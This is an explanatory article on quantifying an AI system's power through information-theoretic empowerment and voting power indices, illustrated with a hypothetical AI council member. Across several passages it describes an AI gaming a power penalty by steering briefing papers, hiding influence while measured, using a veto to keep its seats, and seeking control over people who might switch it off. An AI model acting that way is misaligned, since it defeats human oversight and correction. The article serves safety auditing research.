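# Measuring how much power an AI system holds: empowerment and voting power indices

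## What does it mean to say that an AI system has power?

In discussions of AI safety, an AI system's power is its ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including by changing what people do. Two mathematical traditions offer ways to measure it. *Empowerment*, which comes from information theory and dates from 2005, is the channel capacity, in bits, from an agent's possible actions to the later state of the world, or roughly how much the agent could change what happens next. *Voting power indices* measure how often a member of a group decides the group's outcome. They date from 1946, and social scientists usually treat them as part of cooperative game theory.

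Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give two reasons to quantify power. First, for a wide range of objectives, optimal agents tend to acquire power, so recognising an AI that is amassing power requires a way to measure it. Second, people may lose control through many small, individually unremarkable transfers to AI systems, and noticing this requires tracking how much power people keep.

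Suppose a town council has seven seats and passes a proposal when at least four vote for it. Four people hold one seat each, and an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions with little supervision, casts the other three votes. Between meetings, the agent also runs the town's purchasing account, schedules the water pumps and writes the briefing papers the four people read.

The council is invented, but AI systems with votes exist. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced a digital board member with voting rights, called SKAI, in *First in the Region* (2025). *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, and the fund's *Board of Directors* page lists it as one of eight members. SKAI has since taken part in a board meeting, according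 to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. The fund runs it in a closed loop on a domestic supercomputer and describes two roles for it, voting and analysing documents for the board. The town's agent has more ways to influence outcomes than SKAI does, and once these are included, the word "power" can mean several things.

### Power to, power over, and a share of the prize

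The agent can cut off the water to a street without asking anyone. This is *power to* bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who defined power as a person's present means to some future good, and to the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who equated it with capacity.

The agent has *power over* a councillor if it can word the briefing papers so that she votes for a reservoir she would otherwise have opposed. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard definition in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do.

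Theorists have long disputed whether power over others and power to effect outcomes are two things or one. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes a conception on which all social power reduces to power over others, and a rival one on which the core notion is power to effect outcomes. Some theorists who hold the second view treat power over people as a special case, the capacity to impose one's will on them. Pitkin thought "power over" and "power to" were fundamentally different.

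The dispute affects how to measure power. If power over people is a special case of influence on the world, then a measure of that influence already covers it, provided that the description of the world includes what people do. But such a measure adds influence over a pump to influence over a councillor in the same unit, so someone who cares mainly about the councillor will want to measure the two separately.

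Voting theory also distinguishes two kinds of power. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) separates a voter's potential influence over whether a proposal passes, called I-power, from the voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, called P-power. The two give different figures for the agent in the town council. Suppose the four people vote independently by fair coin toss. The agent's three votes then decide the outcome unless all four people agree, which happens in 2 of the 16 possible patterns, so the agent is decisive 87.5% of the time. If the vote is instead over a fixed grant that the winning side splits, the Shapley-Shubik index, the usual estimate of such a share, gives the agent 60% of the grant.

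Most council business looks like the first case. A road gets built or it doesn't, and everyone lives with the result. The sociologist James Coleman objected to the prize view in 1971 because the consequences of a collective action usually come with the action, so the winners cannot divide them up afterwards. Felsenthal and Machover also suspect that nobody can give the prize view a consistent mathematical form. The prize view still has some use when an AI agent bargains for its share of a budget, but influence better fits the question of what an agent can make happen.

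### Holding power, using it, and being lucky

An AI agent that can change a water system's pump schedule has the power to cut off the water, even if it never changes the schedule. The political theorist Steven Lukes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that power "is a potentiality, not an actuality". This is the natural reading for AI safety, where the worry is often about what a system could do later. But potential is harder to observe than conduct, which is all that a log of past actions records.

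Felsenthal and Machover make a related distinction between the voting power that a rule confers and the power a member actually has. Equal votes do not make two governments equally influential, because influence also depends on skill, political weight and the strength of each side's preferences. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which nobody expects to produce equal results. The 87.5% above measures only the power that the voting rule confers. It is calculated from the three votes and the threshold of four and leaves out the briefing papers, so it may well understate what the agent can do in the council chamber. It does not cover what the agent can do elsewhere.

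Having power also differs from getting one's way. Under the voting rule that the European Community's Council of Ministers used from 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote, which could never change an outcome. Yet it would have been on the winning side, by luck alone, in 32 of the 64 possible combinations of yes and no votes. An auditor who counts how often events go the way an AI system "wanted" will often mistake success for power, because a system trained to share its users' aims will frequently get the outcome it "wanted" even when it has no control over events.

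Some people deny that benefiting from what others do is always mere luck. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that some agents have structural power, but grants that this conflicts with the strong intuition that power works only through an agent's own intentional actions. The philosopher Brian Barry held that intuition and called those who do well without acting "passive beneficiaries". The measures compared here mostly fit Barry's view, because they are based on the difference that the agent's own choice makes.

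### When an AI gains, do people lose?

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) argues that an agent can gain power without other people losing any. This is true of power to do things, though not of power over others, since one party can dominate only if another is dominated. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer grows rich and can do more, and so can the patients.

The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to acquire money, resources and the like. This thesis is about power to do things, not power over people. The inference from "AI systems will gain power" to "people will lose it" switches between these senses, and Bales calls it invalid as it stands.

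Bales then offers two ways to repair it. The first is that an AI system might seek control over people because their labour is useful or because they might switch it off. The second is that it might acquire resources people need, or use its abilities to reshape the world in ways that are bad for them. Three kinds of loss could follow. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, *incapacitation* is people losing the ability to build decent lives, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity losing its say in the direction of civilisation.

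How bad the outcome would be depends on questions that Bales regards as open. One is whether AI systems will have goals with no natural stopping point, such as making as much money as possible for as long as possible, since a system with modest goals needs only modest resources. Another is whether force would serve an AI system better than trade, given that people and their own AI systems might retaliate. The argument from control over people also assumes that AI systems are strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that they neither need people's work nor fear their resistance. The argument from resources is more robust because it does not need this last assumption.

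Bales notes that calling power "zero-sum" in a quantitative sense would require a common measure in which gains and losses can be added up. Some voting indices make power zero-sum by rescaling everyone's values to sum to one, so that any member's gain is matched by losses among the others. Felsenthal and Machover give a small example of what this rescaling can hide. If three voters switch from a unanimity rule to simple majority, each voter's chance of deciding the outcome doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, but each voter's share stays at 1/3.

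### A penalty or an audit

Designers could use a numerical measure of power as a *penalty*, a term they subtract from the agent's reward so that the agent scores worse the more power it has by that measure. An outsider, such as a regulator or the town's own auditor, could also use the measure to assess a system that is already running.

The penalty is harder to get right because the agent optimises against it and can exploit any gap between measured and real power. If the town's agent is penalised for each seat it controls, it may give up a seat but use the briefing papers to steer the new holder, so that its measured power falls while its influence hardly changes. Designers also have to set the penalty so that the agent keeps enough power to be useful, for example to run the town's pumps.

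An auditor may see only logs and access rights, and may not know how the agent would behave in situations it hasn't faced. But she can work slowly, combine several measures and ask questions. The agent or its owner may still game the audit if the result affects them, though nobody has trained the agent step by step to lower the particular measure she uses.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three quantities they compare is by itself a safe objective for an AI system, but they derive a figure for monitoring the power that users keep in a deployed system. It can be calculated from only two statistics in interaction logs: how often people who pursue a goal reach it, and how often they would reach it by chance.

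### The tools

A *Markov game* is a model in which several agents choose actions at each step and the state of the world then changes with known probabilities. For the town, the state might list which pumps are running, how much money is in the account and which proposals have passed. Each week the agent and the four councillors act, and the state changes. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *horizon* is the number of steps one looks ahead, and it can greatly change how much power the agent seems to have. With the purchasing account, the agent can buy some pipes in one week, but over five years its purchases may determine which contractors survive.

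*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one quantity tells you, on average, about another. It equals the entropy of the second quantity minus the entropy that remains once you know the first:

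I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Let X be the position of a switch and Y the state of the pump it controls. Suppose the agent sets the switch up or down with equal probability, and the pump runs exactly when the switch is up. Your uncertainty about the pump's state is 1 bit before you look at the switch and zero afterwards, so the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit.

*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing X could produce. Engineers devised it for telephone lines and the like, where it gives the highest rate at which messages can get through reliably. Here the "line" runs from the agent's actions to the world. A noiseless switch carries 1 bit and a switch that does nothing carries 0. The difference between capacity and the mutual information under the agent's actual policy (its *effective empowerment*) is a version of the difference between holding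 power and using it:

| Switch | How the agent sets it | Mutual information in actual use | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works every time | Up or down with equal chance | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Works every time | Up nine times in ten | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Works every time | Always up | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Does the opposite 11% of the time | Up or down with equal chance | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
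| Does nothing | Any way at all | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In game theory, a *coalition* is any group of members acting or voting together. Felsenthal and Machover dislike the word because it suggests an alliance with a standing agreement, whereas in the mathematics any set of voters counts as a coalition, even if its members have never spoken. Several seats or votes cast as one, like the agent's three, form a *bloc*.

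### Five tests

Five questions run through the comparison of the two kinds of measure.

1. Does the number rise when power rises? If the agent gets a second working switch on a separate pump, its capacity goes from 1 bit to 2, as it should. A share that must sum to one can stay put while everyone's influence doubles.

2. Does it work for groups? A single independent seat on the seven-seat council decides the outcome 31.25% of the time when the others toss coins. Three times that is 93.75%, but the agent's bloc of three decides it 87.5% of the time. Adding up individual scores gives the wrong total, and an AI system that runs as many copies makes the question of who counts as one member a pressing one.

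3. Does it depend on goals? Swap the labels on the pump switch and its capacity is still 1 bit, though anyone who trusts the labels now gets the opposite of what they want every time.

4. Can anyone compute it? Seven voters can split into yes and no camps in 128 ways, and fifty voters in more than a quadrillion. An agent with ten possible actions has 10²⁰ different action sequences over twenty steps.

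5. Can the agent game it? One that leaves a working switch alone for as long as somebody is measuring will show an effective empowerment of zero bits, and it can flip the switch the day after.

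## How does empowerment measure an agent's influence on its future?

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in their 2005 paper *Empowerment* with animals and robots in mind, not AI audits. They were looking for one quantity behind advantages such as sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a bank account, all of which let an agent do more things next. Players of the board game Othello already tracked a rough version of this quantity, the number of moves open to them.

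Counting an agent's moves can give a misleading measure of its influence, because different moves may have the same result and the same move may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used channel capacity instead.

### The definition

Suppose the agent takes n actions in a row from state s. Write Aⁿ for the whole sequence and Sₙ for the state n steps after the start. Empowerment is

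Eₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₙ),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences. To calculate it, list every sequence, work out how likely each final state is after each one, and look for the mix of sequences under which the final state carries the most information about the sequence. The agent need never act according to that mix, which serves only to score the state.

The probabilities have to describe what the agent's actions cause. If the town's agent and its pumps both respond to rain, their behavior will be correlated in the logs even when the agent has no effect on the pumps. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore use the probabilities that result from intervening on the actions, so that a common cause such as rain can't produce the correlation.

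### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, every action sequence leads to exactly one final state. Once you know the sequence, no uncertainty about Sₙ remains, so H(Sₙ | Aⁿ) = 0 and the mutual information is simply H(Sₙ). Now suppose the agent can reach R different states. No distribution over R outcomes has an entropy above log₂ R, and equal probabilities attain that value. The agent can produce equal probabilities by picking one sequence for each reachable state and playing each with probability 1/R. So

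Eₙ(s) = log₂ R.

An agent moves on a floor of square cells. At each step it can go north, south, east or west or stay put, and it doesn't move if it walks into a wall. On an open floor it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. From the corner of a large floor it can reach (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cells. If it starts at the centre of a locked three-by-three room, it can reach at most nine cells without a key. With a key, it can also go through a door in the middle of one wall and reach (n − 1)² cells of the large floor outside.

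| Starting point | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 221 cells, 7.79 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits | 66 cells, 6.04 bits |
| Locked room, no key | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Locked room, with key | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 10 cells, 3.32 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 90 cells, 6.49 bits |

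The key adds nothing to the agent's empowerment over one step, but it adds 3.3 bits over ten steps. Each extra bit means twice as many reachable states, so going from two states to four raises empowerment as much as going from one million to two million.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in simulation. An agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top opens further areas. When its policy is to seek out states with high empowerment, the agent fetches the key and then walks to the middle of the room, although it gets no reward for picking up keys.

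### What noise does

Suppose the open floor is slippery, so that the agent lands in the cell it chooses with probability 0.8 and in each of the other four with probability 0.05. By symmetry, the score is highest when the agent chooses every action with equal probability. The one-step score is then log₂ 5 minus the entropy of where the agent lands once it has chosen, or 2.32 − 1.12 = 1.20 bits, about what 2.3 reliable options would give. If the probability of landing in the chosen cell drops to 0.5, with the rest still split evenly, the score is 0.32 bits. If all five cells are equally likely whatever the agent does, the score is zero. The agent can end up in any of the five cells in all three cases, but the score falls as it loses control over which one.

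Noise is also why the definition needs a maximum. Suppose one button opens a valve, another shuts it, and a third opens or shuts it at random. An agent that presses all three equally often gets 0.67 bits. The best mix uses only the first two buttons, equally often, and gets 1 bit. The third button adds nothing to the agent's empowerment because it only chooses at random between results the agent can already bring about. When the noise is less regular, the best mix has no simple formula, so users compute it with an iterative algorithm. A later section covers how much computation this takes.

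In a continuous world, the score is meaningful only with some noise or rounding. If the agent can turn a valve to any angle from 0 to 90 degrees, reading the angle to the nearest ten degrees gives 3.3 bits, and reading it to the nearest degree gives 6.5. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that the score can grow without limit in an ideal noiseless world unless a resolution is fixed first. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes how, in practice, every state scores close to the maximum when the noise is small compared with the distance between outcomes.

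### How far ahead to look

Over two steps, an agent has 3.17 bits of empowerment in the locked room without a key and 2.58 bits in the corner of the open floor. Over five steps, it still has 3.17 bits in the locked room but 4.39 in the corner. Both results are correct, but someone who measures an agent's power only over a short horizon will miss confinement that matters later, as well as the value of keys, money and access rights.

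Empowerment can stop distinguishing between states when the horizon is long. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found scores between 4.50 and 6.41 bits at ten steps. Once the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other, each cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is better for them than another. Penalising empowerment at that horizon would give the agent no reason to prefer one cell to any other.

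Ji and colleagues replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time. After each step the process continues with probability γ, so the average look-ahead is one step when γ = 0.5 and 19 steps when γ = 0.95. This makes the cut-off gradual, but someone still has to choose γ. In their grid of two areas joined by a narrow door, scores are high at the door and in the middle of each area when γ = 0.5, but the high scores are concentrated around the door when γ = 0.95.

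### What counts as a different outcome

In the 2005 definition, Sₙ is the reading of the agent's own sensor. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make one particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, that control adds nothing to your empowerment. This rule suits an animal choosing where to go, but it would be a poor one for a safety measure, because an agent that could flood a street would score nothing for that ability if it couldn't observe the street. A safety measure needs to use the later state of the world as someone other than the agent would record it.

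That person still has to decide what to record. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open floor and let the agent push it. If the state includes only the agent's position, the five-step score is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as if there were no box. If the state also includes the box's position, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, even though the agent's abilities haven't changed. The score of the town's agent likewise depends on whether the state includes the councillors' votes.

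Too much detail in the state also makes the score uninformative. If the state includes a log of everything the agent has done, every sequence of n actions ends in a different state, so the score is n times log₂ of the number of actions wherever the agent is. Salge and colleagues warn about this uniform score too, and an auditor would get it by including the agent's own activity log in the calculation.

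Measuring empowerment also requires deciding what the agent knows. Suppose that in half of all towns a pump runs when its switch is up, and in the other half it runs when the switch is down. Empowerment is 1 bit if calculated separately for each kind of wiring, but zero if the towns are averaged first, because the switch position then carries no information about the pump. Salge and colleagues cite a proof that this sort of knowledge can never lower average empowerment. The higher figure is safer to use for an AI system that could easily find out how the wiring works.

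### Scripts and reactions

The 2005 definition is *open-loop*, meaning the agent chooses all n actions before taking the first. A *closed-loop* version lets each action depend on what has happened so far. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most scenarios. When nothing is random, an agent can reach the same final states under either version.

In a noisy environment, an agent's empowerment can depend entirely on whether it can observe before acting. Suppose a storm leaves a valve open or shut with equal probability, and the agent can then press a button that reverses it. If the agent must decide beforehand whether to press, the valve ends up open half the time either way, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. If the agent can look first, it can leave the valve in either position, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment.

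Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, built a grid in which a narrow, windy bridge leads to a large open area, and an agent that falls into the water loses all influence. The open-loop score dips in the middle of the bridge because so many fixed action sequences take the agent off the edge, while the closed-loop score climbs steadily towards the open area. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) reported an even sharper contrast in another noisy grid, where the open-loop value fell quickly as the action sequences lengthened and the closed-loop value kept growing. Open-loop empowerment will therefore tend to understate the power of a capable agent in a noisy environment, which is a worse error for a safety measure than overstating it.

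Feedback complicates the mathematics. Once an agent reacts to the world, information flows from the world into its actions as well, and ordinary mutual information mixes up the two directions. An agent that copies the weather onto a disconnected switch would seem to have influence over the weather. *Directed information* separates them:

I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁…Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t = 1 to n.

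Directed information counts, at each step, only what the actions so far tell you about the new state beyond what you knew from the earlier states. Philippe Capdepuy applied it to empowerment in 2011. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts it as the general starting point and uses the name "plasticity" for the flow from observations to actions.

Tiomkin and colleagues use a different formula, *process empowerment*, which is the largest possible mutual information between the final state and all the actions and intermediate states taken together. They acknowledge that this includes the effect of the world's own noise. As a result, process empowerment can be positive for an agent with no influence. If the button is removed, the storm alone sets the valve, but the valve's position after the storm still predicts its final position perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit. A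 formula that measured only the agent's influence would leave out the intermediate states, but Tiomkin and colleagues had no equally convenient algorithm for it.

Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by having a hidden instruction pick one of many reactive policies. Empowerment is then the most an observer can learn about the instruction from the later state. The valve without a button correctly scores zero under this definition.

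### What the agent could do and what it does

Ji and colleagues call the maximum *potential empowerment*, to distinguish it from *effective empowerment*, which is calculated for the policies an agent actually has. In their example, a robot on a hill raises its potential empowerment by climbing to the top, where every route down is open to it, but it has to take the different routes to raise its effective empowerment. An agent that seeks potential empowerment may therefore look idle once it reaches such a position, and an auditor who estimates its influence from its behaviour will get a lower bound at best.

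They also prove that the maximum, the agent's potential empowerment, equals the smallest worst-case error an observer can achieve when forecasting the future state. The observer must publish one forecast before learning which policy the agent will follow. The forecast's error is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the number of bits by which it falls short of a forecast made with knowledge of the policy. In this sense, empowerment measures how far an agent can surprise a well-informed observer. With eight reachable states and no noise, the best forecast gives each state a probability of 1/8, and the agent can always make it wrong by 3 bits.

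### Turner's objections

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), object that the horizon n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount rate, the rate at which it values later rewards less. They also give three small diagrams in which empowerment produces strange results. In one, a state's score depends on whether n is odd or even. The same happens in a hub with three rooms off it if the agent has to move at every step. However large n gets, the hub's empowerment alternates between 1.58 bits for odd n, when the agent can end in any of the three rooms, and zero for even n, when it must end back in the hub.

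The random stopping time of Ji and colleagues handles this case. The agent stops in a room a little under half the time, and the score approaches 0.79 bits as γ approaches 1. The random stopping time also introduces a discount rate, but an auditor may not know a real AI system's discount rate, if it has one.

The other two diagrams show a harder problem. Suppose the town's agent hires one of two contractors this month, and next month the town lays either steel or plastic pipes. In the linked version, each contractor supplies only one kind of pipe. In the free version, the agent chooses the pipes separately. If each month's state records only that month's decision, the agent can reach two states at either horizon in both versions, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But an agent that wants a particular contractor and a particular pipe can be sure of getting both only in the free version.

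To fix this, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the channel from actions to whole trajectories, the sequences of states along the way, instead of to the final state. The linked version has two trajectories and the free version has four, so their scores become 1 bit and 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues had already written in 2005 that the whole sequence of later sensor readings could replace the final one. Turner's group still prefers its own measure, POWER, which averages how well an optimal agent could do across many possible reward functions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says only that POWER "seems better" than empowerment.

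Process empowerment lets the agent react, but it still measures influence only on the final state. In a deterministic world it equals the open-loop score, so the two versions remain tied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues break the tie by maximising the directed information from actions to the full trajectory. In a deterministic world, this maximum is log₂ of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

| Measure | Storm valve with button | Storm valve, no button | Linked choices | Free choices |
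|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, final state | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Process empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Directed information, full trajectory | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The full-trajectory score is right in all four cases, but it overvalues movement within a confined space. In the locked room with no key, the agent can trace 1,197 different paths among the nine cells in five steps, which gives 10.2 bits, compared with 11.6 bits on the open floor. Counting only final states, the scores were 3.17 and 5.93 bits. A confined agent therefore scores nearly as high as a free one, and its score keeps rising as the horizon lengthens.

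Turner's wording would limit the number of different paths, because it allows only *stationary* policies, which respond to the same state in the same way every time. If such a policy is also deterministic, an agent in a nine-cell room must soon repeat itself, and the number stops growing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let behaviour depend on the whole history, so their version has no such limit. The final-state score is still more informative about whether an agent can get out of the room.

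## How do voting power indices measure the ability to decide an outcome?

A pump switch works whatever the councillors do, but whether a vote changes anything usually depends on how the other members vote.

*Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) starts with a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. A proposal passes with more than half. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can. The member with 48% therefore needs one ally, just like the member with 15%, and all three have the same power.

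A few more votes can also give one member all the power. A member with 51% of the votes decides every outcome alone, and the other members have no power, however many of them share the remaining 49%. An auditor who reported an AI system's share of the votes as its share of the power would be wrong in both councils.

### Winning coalitions and pivotal members

A *simple voting game* is a rule that says which coalitions can pass a proposal. N is the set of all n members, and v(S) is 1 if coalition S can pass a proposal and 0 if it can't. The empty coalition must lose, the coalition of all members must win, and adding members to a winning coalition must never make it lose. In Napel's council, the winning coalitions are the three pairs and the full council.

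The game is *weighted* if you can give each member a number of votes and set a quota q so that a coalition wins exactly when its votes add up to at least q. Theorists write this as [q; w₁, …, wₙ]. Napel's council can be written as [50.1; 48, 37, 15] or as [2; 1, 1, 1], since the same coalitions win in both, and the second version makes it obvious that the members have equal power. Some rules, such as the one by which two chambers and a president make federal law in the United States, can't be written this way. The indices still work for these rules because they depend only on which coalitions win.

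A member i is *pivotal* to a coalition S that excludes i if S loses but would win with i added, so that v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = 1. The two main indices both count the coalitions to which a member is pivotal, but they weight those coalitions differently.

### Coin tosses and orderings

The *Penrose-Banzhaf measure* gives every position the same weight:

PB(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that leave out i.

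There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions. If the other members vote independently by fair coin toss, each coalition is equally likely to be the yes side, so the measure is the probability that i is pivotal. In Napel's council, the other two members can vote in four ways. Member i decides the outcome in the two where they disagree, so each member's measure is 1/2.

The *normalised Banzhaf index* divides each member's measure by the sum of all members' measures, which gives 1/3 each here. The result is no longer the probability of any event, and Napel advises care in using it.

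For the *Shapley-Shubik index*, suppose the members declare their support one at a time, in random order. Exactly one of them turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The index is the share of the n! orderings in which that member is i:

SS(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where s is the number of members in S and the sum again runs over coalitions that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which the members of S come first, then i, then everyone else. With five members, it is 1/5 when S is empty or contains all four others, but only 1/30 when S has two members. Being pivotal to a very small or very large coalition therefore counts for up to six times as much as being pivotal to a middling one.

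Napel calculates all three for a council of five in which a proposal needs 51 votes out of 100:

| Member's votes | Penrose-Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.688 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 15 (each of three members) | 0.188 | 0.120 | 0.117 |

In a weighted game, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index never put two members in opposite orders.

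Two lesser-known indices count only *minimal* winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves. Deegan and Packel assume that each of these coalitions is equally likely to form and that its members split the gains equally. Holler counts how many of these coalitions each member belongs to. In the council above, this count gives a member with 15 votes more power than the member with 20.

### An AI with several of nine seats

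Suppose a nine-seat council needs five votes to pass a proposal. An AI system casts k of the votes as a bloc, and a different person holds each of the other seats.

| AI's seats (k) | Share of seats | AI's Penrose-Banzhaf measure | AI's normalised Banzhaf index | AI's Shapley-Shubik index | Each person's Penrose-Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.273 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.273 |
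| 2 | 22% | 0.547 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.781 | 0.455 | 0.429 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.938 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 56% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With three seats, the AI votes alongside six people, who can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If two, three or four of them vote yes, the proposal passes with the AI's three votes and fails without them. Otherwise, the AI's votes don't change the outcome. There are 15 ways to pick two people out of six, 20 to pick three and 15 to pick four, so the AI is pivotal in 50 of the 64 cases, a proportion of 0.781.

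A person is pivotal when the other votes for the proposal come to exactly four. This happens when the AI and exactly one of the other five people vote yes, or when the AI votes no and exactly four of the five vote yes. Each can happen in 5 ways, so a person is pivotal in 10 of the 64 cases, or 0.156. The AI's normalised index is its share of all pivotal cases, 50 / (50 + 6 × 10) = 0.455.

The Shapley-Shubik index counts the bloc as one of seven members. In a random ordering, the number of people ahead of the bloc is equally likely to be anything from zero to six. The AI is pivotal if that number is two, three or four, so its index is 3/7, or 0.429.

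Under the coin-toss assumption, an AI with a third of the seats decides the outcome of nearly four in five votes. With four of the nine seats, it still lacks a majority, but a person decides the outcome only when the other four people all oppose the AI.

### Blocking and initiating

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure lumps together two abilities that the sociologist Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separated. A member's *power to prevent action* is the probability that the member is pivotal, given that the proposal passes. The *power to initiate action* is the same probability given that the proposal fails. Let A be the probability that a proposal passes, which Coleman called the power of the collectivity to act. Then

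power to prevent = PB / 2A, and power to initiate = PB / 2(1 − A).

In the nine-seat council, A is 1/2, so both equal the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Suppose the council grows nervous about an AI with three seats and raises the threshold from five votes to seven:

| Votes needed | Chance a proposal passes | AI's Penrose-Banzhaf measure | AI's power to prevent | AI's power to initiate | AI's Shapley-Shubik index |
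|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.500 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.429 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.172 | 0.344 | 1 | 0.208 | 0.429 |

The AI now needs the support of four of the six people to pass anything, so its Penrose-Banzhaf measure falls by more than half. But the six people have only six votes between them, too few to pass anything without the AI, so the reform also gives it a veto. The Shapley-Shubik index stays the same because the AI is still pivotal in three of the seven positions. The AI can't use a veto to pass a bad proposal, but it could use one to stop the council from taking away its seats.

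Vetoes can also severely limit the whole body's ability to act. Coleman found that the original structure of the UN Security Council left it nearly unable to act and that enlargement made this worse. If every member voted by coin toss and none abstained, the original council of eleven would have passed 2.8% of proposals, and the present council of fifteen would pass 2.6%.

### From Penrose to Coleman

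*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) names Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, as the first person known to have tried to measure voting power. Martin feared that each state's representatives would vote as a bloc and that the large states would have too much power for their size. On the figures that worried him, each bloc's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its votes, though he was right that this is not always the case.

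Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the first proper theory of voting power in 1946. He measured a member's power by how far its chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, because even a powerless member, like Luxembourg under the 1958 rule, wins half of all coin-toss votes by luck. In 1952 he doubled the figure so that it runs from 0 to 1. If r is the chance of being on the winning side, the doubled measure is 2r − 1, which always equals the probability of being pivotal. The AI with three of nine seats, for example, would be on the winning side 89% of the time, so its doubled measure would be 0.78.

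Hardly anyone noticed Penrose's work, and the field began instead with *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954). Shapley and Shubik wanted to find biases that the designers of a legislature had not intended. They adapted the Shapley value, a 1953 formula for what each player can expect to gain from a cooperative game. In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented Penrose's count of pivotal positions. He was criticising weighted voting as a way to follow a US Supreme Court ruling that people's votes should be worth the same as far as possible. The political scientist Douglas Rae reinvented the chance of success in 1969, and Coleman apparently developed his two measures without knowing of Banzhaf's work.

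### Influence and prizes

The Penrose and Banzhaf measures estimate a voter's influence, while the Shapley-Shubik index estimates a voter's share of a prize. For decades, most researchers treated them as rival estimates of the same quantity. In 1995, Felsenthal and Machover called the Shapley-Shubik index the only reasonable one. Three years later, with William Zwicker, they explicitly distinguished influence from a share of a prize.

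On the influence view, members vote according to what they think of the proposal and don't need to make deals. The prize view applies when members bargain before the vote and make a binding agreement on how to divide the winnings. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this can't happen with a secret ballot, because nobody could check who had kept the bargain.

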